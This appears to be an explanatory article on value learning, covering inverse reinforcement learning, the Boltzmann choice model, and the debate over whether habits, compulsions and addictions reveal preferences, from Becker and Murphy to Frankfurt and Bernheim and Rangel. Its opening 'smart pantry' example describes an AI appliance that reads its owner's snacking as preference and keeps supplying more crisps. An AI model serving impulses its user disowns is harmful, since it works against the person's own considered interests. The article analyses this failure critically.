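# Inferring human preferences from automatic or non-deliberate behaviour in value learning

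## How machines learn values from behaviour, and which behaviour is automatic

Value learning is the attempt to build AI systems that work out what people value and act on it, instead of pursuing an objective that a programmer fixed in advance. These systems usually learn from behaviour, such as what people buy, which roads they take and which videos they finish. The method depends on people doing roughly what they value. But much human behaviour is habitual, compulsive, impulsive or prompted by someone else, and researchers disagree about how much such behaviour reveals about a person's values and how a learning system should treat it.

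*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical "smart pantry" that observes what its owner eats and reorders accordingly. It keeps milk in stock and occasionally introduces a new food that the owner likes. But the owner cannot resist Doritos, and has until now managed the weakness by keeping only a few small bags in the house. The pantry records only that the crisps get eaten whenever they are available, so it replaces the small bags with large ones and keeps ordering more. The owner ends up eating far more crisps than intended and would pay little or nothing for the machine. The example stipulates that the manufacturer wants only an appliance that owners enjoy in the long run, so the fault lies in how the pantry infers what the owner wants from what the owner eats.

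The owner's behaviour in the shop also showed restraint, because the owner chose the small bags. Once the pantry does the shopping, the owner no longer makes that choice, and the remaining evidence is what the owner does with an open bag within reach. A system that takes over people's deliberate choices can leave itself with mostly automatic behaviour to learn from.

### From actions to a reward function

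The best-developed technique for value learning is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, a numerical score for states or actions, and searches by trial and error for the behaviour that collects the most reward. IRL starts from behaviour and infers a reward function. The AI system, or learner, records what a person does in each situation. It then assumes a planner, a process that turns a reward function into behaviour. The standard assumption is that people choose whatever brings them the most reward over time, with some error. Finally, the learner searches for a reward function under which such a planner would have acted as the person did. In the pantry example, the owner eats crisps most evenings, and the learner assumes that people eat what they like best, so it gives crisps a high score.

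Inverse reinforcement learning can work very well. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) survey it and an older, related method from econometrics. The largest published use they know of is a Google Maps project that fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

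Even with the right planner, a learner cannot determine the reward function from behaviour alone. In ten situations with three possible actions each, the reward function contains thirty unknown numbers, but behaviour provides only twenty independent ones, because the three choice probabilities in each situation must add up to one. Analysts close the gap with assumptions, such as fixing the reward of one action in every situation. A bad assumption can go unnoticed for a long time, because a wrong reward function can still fit the data. Rawat and Rust show that setting each action's reward to the logarithm of how often the person takes it reproduces the observed behaviour perfectly, although this reward function generally differs from the true one. The difference shows when the environment changes so that actions lead to different results, as when a cupboard begins to fill itself with large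 bags. Two reward functions that fitted past behaviour equally well can then predict different behaviour. Accurately predicting what people do is therefore weak evidence that a learner has found what they want.

Since people are inconsistent, learners rarely assume flawless choice. The most common substitute is the Boltzmann model:

$$P(a) \propto \exp(\beta\,U(a))$$

Here $a$ is one of the actions open to the person, $P(a)$ is the probability that the person takes it, and $U(a)$ is its expected utility, a number for how much the person wants what the action is likely to bring. The sign $\propto$ means "proportional to". Dividing each $\exp(\beta U(a))$ by the sum of these values over all available actions gives the actual probabilities. $\beta$ is the "rationality parameter". Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) explain in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that at $\beta = 0$ the person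 chooses at random, and as $\beta$ goes to infinity the person always takes the best option.

Suppose one snack is worth a single unit more than the other. At $\beta = 1$ the person picks it about 73 per cent of the time, at $\beta = 3$ about 95 per cent. The learner uses the same arithmetic backwards. If the owner takes crisps over an apple on 95 evenings out of 100, and the learner has set $\beta$ to 1, then crisps must be worth $\ln(95/5)$, or about 2.9 units, more than apples. (It has to set $\beta$ to something, because only the product of $\beta$ and $U$ affects behaviour.)

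The Boltzmann model cannot represent a person who chooses the worse option most of the time. For any $\beta$ above zero, the better option is the more likely choice, so a steady pull towards something the person would rather avoid would be read as a strong preference for it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object more generally that random error does not account for the systematic ways in which people depart from optimal choice. The model is still used, for example in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), which deals with people who are learning what they like. One of the paper's two approaches models their choices as settling over time into the Boltzmann pattern. The paper states that the formula is not itself a model of learning, and adds a separate condition under which the person's estimates converge on the true reward.

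Researchers also disagree somewhat about what the randomness represents. Early Bayesian versions of IRL treated an out-of-character choice as a failure to optimise. Econometricians, as Rawat and Rust describe them, get nearly the same formula by assuming that the person always chooses optimally but sees things the analyst does not. If someone eats crisps one evening when they usually wouldn't, that could be a mistake under the first interpretation or a decision made for an unrecorded reason under the second.

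### What makes an act automatic

In everyday speech, "automatic" describes many kinds of behaviour. Typical examples in *Automaticity*, Moors's (2016) review of the psychological research, are blinking, typing, riding a bicycle, lashing out in anger and eating the bowl of nuts in front of you. The psychologist John Bargh distinguished four features that such acts may have or lack: intention, awareness, efficiency and control. In *The Unbearable Automaticity of Being*, Bargh and Chartrand describe a fully conscious act as one that a person knows about, starts by an act of will, spends effort on and can stop. Automatic behaviour lacks at least one of these features.

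Moors defines the features more precisely. A person controls a process when they have a goal concerning it and that goal brings about the desired state. This control is intention when the goal is to start the process, and control in Bargh's narrower sense when the goal is to prevent, change or interrupt it. An efficient process needs little attention. A process is unconscious if the person is unaware of what triggered it, of its result, or of the step from one to the other.

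The four features do not always occur together, although psychologists once expected every process to be conscious on all four or automatic on all four. Bargh and Chartrand trace two lines of research, one on practised skills, which run without effort but need an act of will to start, and one on early perception, which needs neither. Moors reviews experiments that separate the features further. In one series, a stop signal that participants could not consciously see still made them halt or delay their responses, which is control without awareness of the signal. In another, telling people about subliminal advertising reduced its effect on what they then chose. These small laboratory effects show that the features can separate, but not how often they do. Still, *The Mythical Number Two* (Melnikoff and Bargh, 2018) rejects the division of mental processes into two types altogether and argues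 that it has held research back. Moors offers the more practical advice that anyone who calls a process automatic should specify which features they mean.

Ordinary acts show the same spread. The entries below are for typical cases, and a clinician could quarrel with several of them.

| Kind of act | Everyday example | Intended? | Aware of it? | Effortful? | Can the person stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
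| Reflex | Pulling a hand off a hot stove | No | Usually only afterwards | No | Hardly |
| Tic | A repeated shrug of one shoulder | Not in the usual sense; an urge often comes first | Often | No, though holding it back is | For a while |
| Habit | Driving the usual way to work on a day off | Not at that moment | Partly | No | Yes, once noticed |
| Impulse | Eating the nuts on the table | Barely | Yes | No | Yes, with effort |
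| Compulsion | Going back a fifth time to check a locked door | Yes, under a felt pressure | Yes | Often | With great difficulty |
| Suggested action | Keeping the pension plan that an employer preselected | Sometimes | Of the act, often not of the influence | Little | Yes |
| Skilled performance | Touch-typing a letter | Yes | Of the letter, not of each keystroke | Little | Yes |

Bargh's four features describe how an act comes about, not whether the person approves of it on reflection, which philosophers call endorsement. The compulsive checker's trips to the door are intended, conscious and tiring, so they resemble deliberate acts on three of the four features, yet few people would take the fifth trip as a sign of what the checker values. The typist's keystrokes take almost no thought but serve the typist's purposes well. A learner that discarded everything automatic would therefore lose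 the useful evidence from typing while keeping much of the misleading evidence from checking.

Suggested acts are odd in another way. The employee knows which pension plan is in force but may be unaware of the step from the form's layout to the choice. That step is one of the three parts in Moors's definition, and the one an outside observer is least likely to see.

### Stored values and worked-out consequences

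Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) describe habits as associations in memory between a context and a response, which form when a person repeats a rewarded action in the same context. After that, the context brings the response to mind directly.

Computer scientists have a related distinction, between model-free and model-based control. Under model-free control, an agent keeps a running score for each action in each situation and acts on the scores. A standard rule for updating them is Q-learning, which Rawat and Rust set out in full:

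$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,]$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the stored value of action $a$ in situation $s$, $r$ is the reward the agent has just received, and $s'$ is the situation it is now in. The $\max$ term is the highest stored value among the actions available in $s'$, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, discounts that value because it lies in the future. (Rawat and Rust write this discount as $\beta$, which is unrelated to the $\beta$ of the Boltzmann model.) The bracket is the difference between the reward plus the discounted future value and the stored value $Q(s,a)$, and $\alpha$ sets how far the stored value moves to close that gap. The rule is called model-free because it doesn't require knowing which situations each action leads to.

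A model-based agent has that knowledge and calculates afresh each time:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\,V(s')$$

where $p(s'|s,a)$ is the probability that the action leads to situation $s'$ and $V(s')$ is the most the agent can hope for from there.

The two kinds of agent behave differently when something that used to be good turns bad. Suppose that pressing a button on a vending machine has a stored value of 10, walking past is worth 0, a press has no effect on later rewards, and $\alpha$ is 0.2. The agent then comes to find the crisps disgusting, so that each bag gives a reward of −5. The model-based agent predicts that the button will deliver crisps, and stops pressing it at once. The model-free agent keeps pressing while its stored value falls to 7, 4.6, 2.7 and 1.1, and then to just below zero after the fifth bag. An observer who assumed that this agent was model-based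 would conclude from the five presses that it liked the crisps. If people act partly on stored values, a learner that assumes they always plan could make the same error.

Habits and model-free control are defined differently, although Bargh, Wood and Melnikoff (2020) put them side by side in the title of a collection they edited, *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control*. In the psychologists' account, a setting triggers a response, with no mention of value, whereas a model-free agent still compares scores and picks the highest.

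### Several things a person can value at once

All of this assumes that a person's values are a single thing for the learner to find. Butlin's *AI Alignment and Human Reward* lists four ways in which people treat things as valuable. They choose them, or are disposed to. They hold attitudes towards them, such as desires, intentions and beliefs about what is good. Their brains store values for actions and outcomes, of the kind that reinforcement learning describes. They also have dispositions to treat certain stimuli as valuable in the first place, including dispositions to take pleasure in things and what Butlin calls the reward function.

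Butlin uses "reward function" in a narrower sense than IRL, where it means whatever score best explains behaviour. Butlin means an inborn disposition to treat stimuli such as food, company or injury as good or bad for the purpose of learning, from which a person's other values grow. Butlin gives reasons for making this disposition the target of alignment and reasons for doubting that choice. One reason for doubt is that people seem to have several systems for learning values, which may not share a single reward function.

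The pantry's owner can value crisps in some of these ways and not in others. The owner reliably chooses them, wants to eat fewer of them, has a high stored value for reaching into the bag, and was born with a taste for food, though not for this brand. All of this can be true at once, and observing more snacking will not settle which kind of value the pantry should serve. That requires a normative assumption, which is a premise about what counts as a person's values.

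Kleinberg and colleagues define "preferences" in a footnote as what people would choose if they chose more deliberately and consciously, and they concede that nobody can hope to measure true preferences. Under that definition, the pantry has failed to learn its owner's preferences. If preferences are dispositions to choose, as one entry in Butlin's list has it, the pantry has learned them rather well, and the owner's complaint needs another explanation. Kleinberg and colleagues also note that in predictable surroundings, with enough practice, quick automatic responses can be substantially better than considered ones.

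### Five views and four questions

Five views on how a learner should treat such behaviour run through the literature:

- Habits and compulsions are preferences like any other, and a learner should count them at face value.
- Only behaviour that the person endorses on reflection counts as evidence of values.
- Habits are evidence of values, provided the learner models how the habits formed.
- Unreflective action can show what a person values better than deliberation does.
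- Behaviour alone cannot separate values from compulsion or habit, so the learner needs assumptions or evidence from elsewhere.

Some of the disagreement is about what the word "values" means, and no experiment will settle that part. Evidence could at least partly answer four other questions. Do habitual and compulsive acts follow the person's current goals, or do they continue after the goals have changed, as the button-pressing did? Do acts produced by suggestion, defaults or persuasion express the values of the person who performs them, or the values of whoever influenced that person? Can a learning system tell automatic behaviour from deliberate choice with the data it is likely to have? Are people better served when systems give automatic behaviour less weight?

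## The view that habits and compulsions are preferences like any other

On this view the pantry made no mistake. Its owner had an open bag within reach, could have left it alone, and ate the crisps. The owner may sincerely say that they would rather eat fewer, but saying so requires no sacrifice, whereas they ate the crisps knowing the drawbacks and accepting them.

Defenders of this view argue that if a large enough incentive would have changed what a person did, the person could have acted otherwise, so the act was a choice. They also argue that outsiders have no better evidence of what someone wants than what that person chooses when the choice has real consequences. Doctors, relatives and designers of AI systems who claim to know better, they say, often have their own preferences about how other people should live.

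### Addiction as a plan

The economist Paul Samuelson gave the idea its standard form in 1938, when he proposed basing the theory of consumer demand on purchases alone, without assumptions about pleasure or satisfaction. A shopper who can afford either apples or crisps and buys crisps has revealed a preference for crisps. Samuelson required only that choices be consistent, so the same shopper must not buy the apples on another day when the crisps are still affordable. This approach, which economists call revealed preference, does not depend on how a choice came about. Habitual choices can be as consistent as considered ones, and compulsive choices may be more consistent because compulsive people are so predictable.

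Addiction still looked like an exception, since addicts seem to ignore the future and to change their minds with their mood. Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, claim that even strong addictions are usually rational, in the sense that the addict follows a consistent plan to get the most utility over time. In their model a person's utility at any moment depends on three things:

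$$u(t) = u\,[\,y(t),\,c(t),\,S(t)\,], \qquad \dot{S}(t) = c(t) - \delta S(t)$$

Here $c$ is current consumption of the addictive good, $y$ is consumption of everything else, and $S$ is a stock built up by past consumption of $c$. The second equation gives the rate at which the stock changes: each cigarette adds to it, and a fraction $\delta$ fades in each period. (The full version also has a term for money spent on changing the stock directly.) Suppose someone smokes ten cigarettes a day and 5 per cent of the stock fades daily. The stock then settles at 200, where the daily loss equals the daily addition. If the smoker quits, the stock halves in about two weeks.

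For a harmful good, a larger stock of past consumption lowers overall utility through poorer health and tolerance. Tolerance means that the same ten cigarettes satisfy a long-time smoker less than a beginner. The larger stock also raises the value of one more cigarette, so the long-time smoker loses more by going without. Becker and Murphy attribute this second effect to a kind of learning by doing.

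A smoker who looks ahead also counts the damage that today's cigarette will do later, and a larger stock makes that damage worse. Past smoking therefore increases present smoking only if the pull outweighs the growing cost:

$$(\sigma + 2\delta)\,\alpha_{cS} > -\alpha_{SS}$$

The left side contains $\alpha_{cS}$, which measures how strongly the stock raises the value of another cigarette, and $\sigma$, the rate at which the person discounts the future. On the right, $-\alpha_{SS}$ measures how quickly the harm from each addition to the stock grows. Impatient people are more prone to harmful addictions, as are people for whom the effects of past use fade quickly.

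The model predicts that smokers will cut back as soon as they learn that cigarettes will be more expensive next year, whereas smokers who ignored the future would not cut back until the price rose. This is because smoking a cigarette today makes next year's cigarettes more worth having. If a smoker expects to smoke fewer of them next year, today's cigarette is worth less.

Becker and Murphy also respond to the objection that real addicts are often miserable. They argue that people often become addicted because a divorce or a death has made them unhappy, and that they would be even unhappier if someone stopped them from consuming. If that is right, an AI system that kept an addict supplied would be helping the addict.

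### What smokers did when states announced tax rises

Becker and Murphy, with Michael Grossman, tested the price prediction in 1994 and found that American states sold fewer cigarettes in years before a price rise. Gruber and Köszegi (2001), in *Is Addiction "Rational"?*, doubt that this showed foresight. Legislatures had enacted only eight of the 160 changes in state cigarette taxes between 1973 and 1996 at least a year ahead, so most smokers could hardly have known about them that early. Those who did know might have stocked up, which would raise sales before the change. When Gruber and Köszegi used taxes in place of prices and allowed each state its own trend over time, they found the opposite of the 1994 result, with higher taxes next year associated with more smoking this year.

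They then ran a better test, looking at smoking between the date a legislature passed a cigarette tax increase and the date the increase took effect. For 68 increases the gap was at least a month. The smoking data came from American birth records, which since 1989 have noted whether the mother smokes and how much, for about four million births a year. Smoking fell after a tax had passed but before it took effect, which rules out the idea that smokers consider only the present. New mothers are not typical smokers, though, and they have unusual reasons to think about the future.

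Kaestner and Callison, in *An Assessment of the Forward-Looking Hypothesis of the Demand for Cigarettes*, also describe their results as generally supporting the hypothesis that smokers look ahead. *Rational Addictive Behavior and Cigarette Smoking* reports that younger and less educated people behave much more myopically than older and better educated ones. This finding is in tension with Becker and Murphy's view that falling smoking among the young was persuasive evidence of foresight.

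Gruber and Köszegi's other finding is a bigger problem for the view that smokers smoke as much as they want to. They built a second model in which smokers also look ahead but discount inconsistently, giving the present extra weight over all later times. Such a smoker sincerely plans to quit next month, then puts it off again when next month comes. This model also predicts that people cut down when they hear of a future tax, and Gruber and Köszegi could not distinguish it from Becker and Murphy's model using their data. The two models have very different implications for the smoker's welfare. In Becker and Murphy's model, smokers need no protection from their own choices, so a tax should cover only the harm to other people. Gruber and Köszegi value the harm that inconsistent smokers do to themselves at around $30 a pack, about a hundred times the estimated harm to others, and even modest inconsistency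 would justify a tax at least a dollar higher. Smokers' response to future prices is good evidence that they look ahead, but it does not show whether they want to smoke as much as they do.

### The gun to the head

The economist Caplan (2006), in *The Economics of Szasz*, extends the view well beyond cigarettes. He takes the psychiatrist Thomas Szasz's claim that a diagnosis of mental illness is usually a moral judgement in medical language, and restates it in terms of consumer theory. A constraint limits what a person can do, and a preference ranks the things they can do. In his view, a paralysed man cannot walk, whereas an alcoholic has an unusually strong preference for alcohol over other goods.

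Caplan notes that the American Psychiatric Association voted in 1973 to take homosexuality off its list of mental illnesses, although the medical evidence had not changed. This is probably the best argument for the face-value view in value learning, because a system built in 1970 that discounted whatever psychiatrists considered disordered would have discounted gay people's relationships.

For unclear cases, Caplan proposes the "gun-to-the-head test", which checks whether a change in incentives alone would change the behaviour. If an alcoholic stops drinking at gunpoint, he could have stayed sober all along. If the threat makes no difference, he very probably cannot do otherwise. Milder incentives are usually enough. Caplan cites research showing that demand for hard drugs falls as the price rises, and that many heavy users of alcohol and drugs give them up for a moderate payment. Some alcoholics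 say they want to change, but Caplan observes that expressing regret is a very effective way to avoid blame.

In a later post, *The Depression Preference*, Caplan concedes that many alcoholics would press a button that removed their craving. He calls this a meta-preference, a preference about which preferences to have, and does not think it cancels the preference itself. People with a gene that makes them dislike coriander did not choose the dislike and might be glad to lose it, but they still prefer not to eat coriander.

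Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, has been arguing with Caplan about this for years. In *Contra Caplan on Mental Illness*, Alexander (2015) compares two people who spend a week missing work, failing to concentrate and lying in bed. Alice has depression and an attention disorder, and Bob has the flu. Although they behave identically, Caplan's theory attributes Alice's behaviour to a preference and Bob's to a constraint. Caplan replies in *Scott Alexander on Mental Illness* that flu changes both what people want to do and what they can do, citing his own test showing that he can bench-press less when he is ill.

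In *Contra Contra Contra Caplan On Psych*, Alexander (2020) replies that the flu's effect on how much people can bench-press is not why they mind having it. He then applies Caplan's test, whether someone could act differently at gunpoint, to other physical complaints. He once had an itch from shingles, and would have sat on his hands if threatened with a gun. He could probably have suppressed a cough too, and someone with a migraine would go to a loud party to avoid being shot. Under Caplan's test, these illnesses would count as preferences for scratching, coughing and lying in dark rooms.

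Alexander's own proposal divides preferences into goals, which people are content to have, and urges, which they would rather be without. People act on whichever is stronger at the time. In one of his examples, a man's goal of staying sober and looking after his family has a strength of 100 and his urge to drink has a strength of 200, so he drinks. Medication takes 20 off the urge, while a support group, a therapist and a threat of dismissal add 20, 10 and 20 to the goal. The urge is still stronger, at 180 to 150, so he keeps drinking. He then puts down $20,000 that he will lose if he relapses and reads a book on self-control, each of which adds 20 to the goal. At 190 to 180 he stays sober, until a friend dies, he drops the support group, and the urge is stronger again. On Alexander's account he wanted to be sober throughout, but a learner that inferred his preferences from his behaviour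 in each period would conclude that he had preferred drinking, then sobriety, then drinking again.

Caplan has a good reply to the idea of discounting urges. He suspects that even today most gay teenagers would take a pill that removed their attraction to their own sex, and he asks whether that makes them sick. Alexander concedes the difficulty and describes gay people in a traditional religious community who would rather be straight. What people endorse depends partly on what their neighbours approve of. When people keep doing something despite suffering disapproval for it, their behaviour can be more credible than a stated wish to be different.

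### Whether a controllable act is a valued one

The gun-to-the-head test measures whether a person who has the goal of stopping an act can stop it, which is roughly what Moors means by control. Caplan needs a further premise to get from this result to what the person values. He states it in his reply to Alexander, where he claims that preferences and constraints cover every case, so anyone who does something either wanted to or had to.

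In *Sure, Whatever, Let's Try Another Contra Caplan On Mental Illness*, Alexander denies that there is a sharp boundary between disliking something and being incapable of it. He imagines a runner who normally stops after five kilometres. A demon uses threats and bribes to make the runner go 7.1 kilometres, but no threat can make him go 7.2. It would be odd to say that the runner merely disliked the last hundred metres he ran but was incapable of the next hundred, when both were hard in the same way.

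Even if the premise holds, "wanted to" means only that nothing forced the person to act. Using a learning system to act on preferences inferred this way requires the further assumption that people are better off when they get more of what they want in this weak sense.

That assumption works up to a point for the migraine. While she has the headache, the sufferer does want the room dark, and would welcome a system that dimmed the lights. But a system that had learned only that she likes the dark would also dim them when she is well, and would have no reason to order painkillers. Alexander imagines a harder case, in which a machine beams into Caplan's head a strong urge to slap himself in the face. Caplan could in theory resist, so on this view the slapping counts as a preference. But he doesn't enjoy it or think it reasonable, and he wouldn't want a robot to do it for him.

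Caplan's evidence on payments also poses a problem for his own view. He describes people whose taste for alcohol or drugs is so strong that they willingly risk family and career for it, yet he reports that many heavy users will abstain for a moderate sum. If a single number measured how much such a person values the drug, it would have to be larger than the value of a family and smaller than the value of the payment. Heavy discounting could reconcile the two, because the payment arrives soon and the family breaks up later. Becker and Murphy's definition of rationality permits any degree of discounting, even complete disregard for the future, so calling a preference rational in their sense is only a weak reason to satisfy it. A system that supplied the drug would serve the person's preferences this evening and leave the consequences to their later self, who is in effect someone else.

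Clinical and laboratory research can show more directly than responses to incentives whether addicts pursue their current goals. A response to incentives shows only that the behaviour can be influenced, which matters a great deal for treatment and taxes but much less for deciding what the person values.

### How a Boltzmann learner adopts the view by default

Designers of learning systems who use the Boltzmann model commit themselves to something close to Caplan's position, though few intend to. The model has a single term, $U$, for everything that reliably moves a person to act, and designers interpret that term as what the person wants.

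Take a smoker who lights up on 9 of 10 occasions when a cigarette is available. The model gives

$$\frac{P(\text{smoke})}{P(\text{abstain})} = \exp\big(\beta\,[\,U(\text{smoke}) - U(\text{abstain})\,]\big) = \frac{0.9}{0.1} = 9$$

With $\beta = 1$, the utility gap is $\ln 9$, or about 2.2 units in favour of smoking. The gap would be the same even if the smoker said before every cigarette that they wished they could stop, because the formula does not include what the smoker says. Setting $\beta$ to 3 would shrink the gap to about 0.7, still in favour of smoking.

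The learner also cannot attribute the nine cigarettes to error, because a Boltzmann chooser takes the better option at least half the time. Suppose the smoker would rather abstain, by one unit. With $\beta = 1$, the probability of smoking on each occasion is then about 27 per cent, and the chance of nine or more cigarettes in ten is about one in 18,000. Lowering $\beta$ makes the smoker more erratic, but even at $\beta = 0$, where they choose at random, nine or more would happen only about 1 per cent of the time, so the learner will always rate it more plausible that the smoker prefers to smoke.

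More data makes the problem worse, because a craving biases every choice in the same direction and so doesn't average out as random errors do. After ten occasions, the estimate of 2.2 has a standard error of about 1, so it is still quite uncertain. After a thousand occasions with the same proportion of cigarettes, the standard error is about 0.1, and the learner is nearly certain of an estimate that may have the wrong sign.

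Watching how a smoker responds to incentives does not separate craving from preference either. One smoker might value smoking over abstaining by 2.2 units. Another might prefer abstaining by one unit, but have a craving that adds 3.2 units of pull towards smoking without changing what they value. If both have $\beta = 1$, both smoke 90 per cent of the time. A fine that takes 5 units off the value of smoking lowers each smoker's net pull from 2.2 to −2.8, and each then smokes about 6 per cent of the time. Both have shown that they can stop when smoking costs enough, and a Boltzmann learner would infer the same liking for cigarettes in each.

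## The view that only behaviour a person endorses counts

People who think that only endorsed behaviour counts would have a learner infer that a smoker who is content to smoke likes cigarettes. If an equally heavy smoker would rather abstain, they would have the learner infer little more than a craving.

This view does not require behaviour to be deliberate. The typist's keystrokes count, and the compulsive checker's fifth trip to the door doesn't.

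### Addicts who behave identically

The standard philosophical statement of the view is Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take a drug. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, a first-order desire. Frankfurt defines a person's will as the desire that actually moves them to act, and a second-order volition as wanting a particular desire to be one's will.

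A person can have a second-order desire without a second-order volition. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats addicts and would like to feel their craving in order to understand them better. The doctor wants to desire the drug but does not want to act on that desire, and might sensibly lock the drug away first.

The same distinction weakens Caplan's comparison between a craving for alcohol and a dislike of coriander. People may have a second-order desire to be rid of either. But people who hate coriander are happy to act on their dislike while it lasts, whereas many alcoholics object to drinking even while they crave it. A learner that followed Frankfurt would discount these alcoholics' drinking but still keep coriander out of the food of people who hate it.

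Frankfurt's best-known examples are three addicts with the same physical addiction, who all inevitably give in to it. The unwilling addict hates the addiction and tries everything to overcome it. The willing addict is delighted with it and would try to renew the craving if it ever faded. The third, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, can be clever about getting the drug but never considers whether to want it. A wanton acts on whichever desire is strongest and does not care which one that is.

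A Boltzmann learner that recorded only how often each addict took the drug would infer the same reward function for all three. On Frankfurt's account, the learner should help the unwilling addict to stop and leave the willing addict's supply alone. Frankfurt gives no guidance about the wanton, who has no second-order volition to respect.

*Frankfurt's Unwilling and Willing Addicts*, a 2017 defence of Frankfurt's position in the journal *Mind*, describes the willing and the unwilling addict as both lacking control over what they do, but differing in whether their actions express who they are. The gun-to-the-head test measures control, so it cannot distinguish between them.

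The addicts also behave identically only when the drug is within reach. A longer record of the unwilling addict would probably include discarded supplies and failed treatments, much as the pantry owner's shopping included small bags. Such acts are useful evidence, but they show only that the person has some desire not to take the drug. Frankfurt allows that a wanton may also have this desire, perhaps because of conditioning. A wanton who threw the drug away on Monday and bought more on Tuesday would leave much the same record as someone sincerely trying to quit.

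Most habits raise a similar problem, because people have never considered whether they approve of them. Someone who drives the usual way to work has probably formed no opinion about the desire to turn left at the church. If a learner counted only behaviour that people had endorsed, it would lose most of its data. A weaker version of the view, which counts all behaviour except what people disown, is much more practical.

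### Watson on desiring and valuing

Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, agrees that people can act on desires that are not fully their own, but disagrees with Frankfurt about what makes a desire a person's own. He argues that people deciding what to do usually ask which course of action is most worth pursuing, rather than which of their desires they would like to act on, and may choose one they previously had no desire to pursue.

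Watson therefore separates valuing something, which involves judging it good or worthwhile, from merely desiring it. In one of his examples, a mother has a sudden urge to drown her screaming child in the bath. In another, a squash player who is losing badly wants to smash the opponent in the face with the racquet. Watson holds that they see nothing good in these acts, not even a small good that other considerations outweigh.

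He distinguishes a person's valuational system, the considerations that produce their judgements about what to do, from their motivational system, the considerations that move them to act. The two overlap a great deal, but cravings and rages can move people without any support from their values. In these terms, ordinary IRL recovers the motivational system and treats it as the valuational one.

Watson admits that the distinction is hard to draw in behavioural terms, because valuing something partly consists in being disposed to try to get it. He suggests identifying people's values with the principles and ends that, "in a cool and non-self-deceptive moment", they would say define a good life. A learner watching two addicts would therefore have to ask them what they thought worth doing, preferably when they weren't having a craving. Some psychologists doubt that calm reflection is as reliable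 as this assumes. Caplan would object that people can easily profess values they don't hold. Watson has a partial answer, because he holds that never being inclined to act on a supposed value, even in suitable circumstances, is evidence against having it.

Frankfurt's and Watson's questions usually have the same answer, because a reason for doing something is also a reason for wanting to act on the desire to do it. But Watson's question can be answered for more of a person's ordinary habits. The commuter has no opinion about the desire to turn left, but does think getting to work is worthwhile.

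Watson also doesn't want people to ignore their appetites. Eating is valuable partly because it is enjoyable, and it is enjoyable only because people get hungry. A machine that abolished hunger and supplied tasteless capsules would take away something that most people value. Even when someone doesn't value a desire, they have a reason to relieve the discomfort it causes, either by satisfying it or by other means, such as Watson's examples of tranquillisers and cold showers. An assistant would therefore have good reason to relieve an unwilling addict's craving, but supplying the drug would be only one way of doing so.

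### Choices that economists would set aside

Economists have traditionally trusted people's choices more than their statements. Bernheim and Rangel (2004), in *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes*, also rely on choices but argue that some of them are mistakes. Their model assumes that addicts' drug use is often a mistake, that experience makes addicts sensitive to cues in their surroundings that trigger such mistakes, and that they understand this sensitivity and plan around it.

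In Bernheim and Rangel's model, a cue such as a friend lighting a cigarette can put the addict into a "hot" mode. *Bernheim and Rangel (2004) on Cues and Addiction* (2015), a blog outline of the article, says that a person in this mode consumes the drug irrespective of preferences. The more someone has used the drug, the more sensitive they are to cues. Otherwise, the addict decides in the normal way, and may choose to avoid the friend or enter a clinic. Addicts in Becker and Murphy's model also look ahead, but all their consumption is planned.

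The model treats drug use as sometimes rational and sometimes a mistake triggered by cues (Bernheim and Rangel, 2005, *From neuroscience to public policy*). An early draft, *Addiction, Cognition, and the Visceral Brain* (2002), attributes the mistakes to cues that lead the brain to represent the decision incompletely, while the underlying preferences stay the same.

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, then propose a general rule for people whose choices conflict. Roughly, one option is better than another if the person never chooses the other when both are available:

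$$x\,P^*\,y \iff y \notin C(X,d)\ \text{ for every } (X,d) \in G \text{ with } x, y \in X$$

Here $x\,P^*\,y$ means that $x$ is better than $y$. $X$ is the set of available options, and $d$ is a circumstance that may affect the choice but should not affect the evaluation, such as the order of the options or the time of choosing. $C(X,d)$ is the set of options the person is willing to choose from $X$ under $d$, and $G$ is the set of choice situations that the analyst accepts as evidence. If $G$ includes at least one situation for every finite set of options, the rule never produces a cycle in which $a$ is better than $b$, $b$ is better than $c$ and $c$ is better than $a$. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that no other rule can rank more options without overruling some choice in $G$.

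Suppose a smoker, asked on Sunday to make a binding choice for Monday, chooses to abstain. If left to choose on Monday, when a colleague is smoking nearby, the same person smokes. If $G$ includes both choices, the rule ranks neither option above the other. If the analyst excludes Monday's choice, the rule ranks abstaining higher, and if the analyst excludes Sunday's choice instead, it ranks smoking higher. The rule requires that $y$ is never chosen, which is easier to satisfy with fewer situations, so each exclusion can add rankings but cannot remove any.

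The smoker's choices do not show which exclusion is right. Bernheim and Rangel acknowledge that some people would trust the earlier choice, because making it in advance protects it from lapses of self-control. Others would trust the later one, reasoning that people appreciate a reward properly only when it is in front of them.

To decide such cases, Bernheim and Rangel look for evidence that the person failed to process available information. They describe someone who chooses one option after hearing all the alternatives described aloud, and another after receiving part of the description in writing. If the room was dark or the person is blind, the first choice is the better guide. Similarly, American visitors to Britain often look only left before stepping into the road, although they know that traffic comes from the right. This doesn't show that they want to be run over. On addiction, Bernheim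 and Rangel cite neuroscientific evidence that repeated drug use damages the brain's ability to forecast rewards when cues for the drug are present. They would therefore disregard choices made when those cues are present and rely on others, such as commitments made in advance.

Whether the smoker's Monday cigarette was a mistake depends on whether a craving is a forecasting error. Bernheim and Rangel do not treat hunger as one. They say that hunger changes how good it is to eat, so someone who refuses a meal after lunch and accepts one at dinner has not been inconsistent. If a craving made smoking more worthwhile in the same way, the cigarette would not be a mistake.

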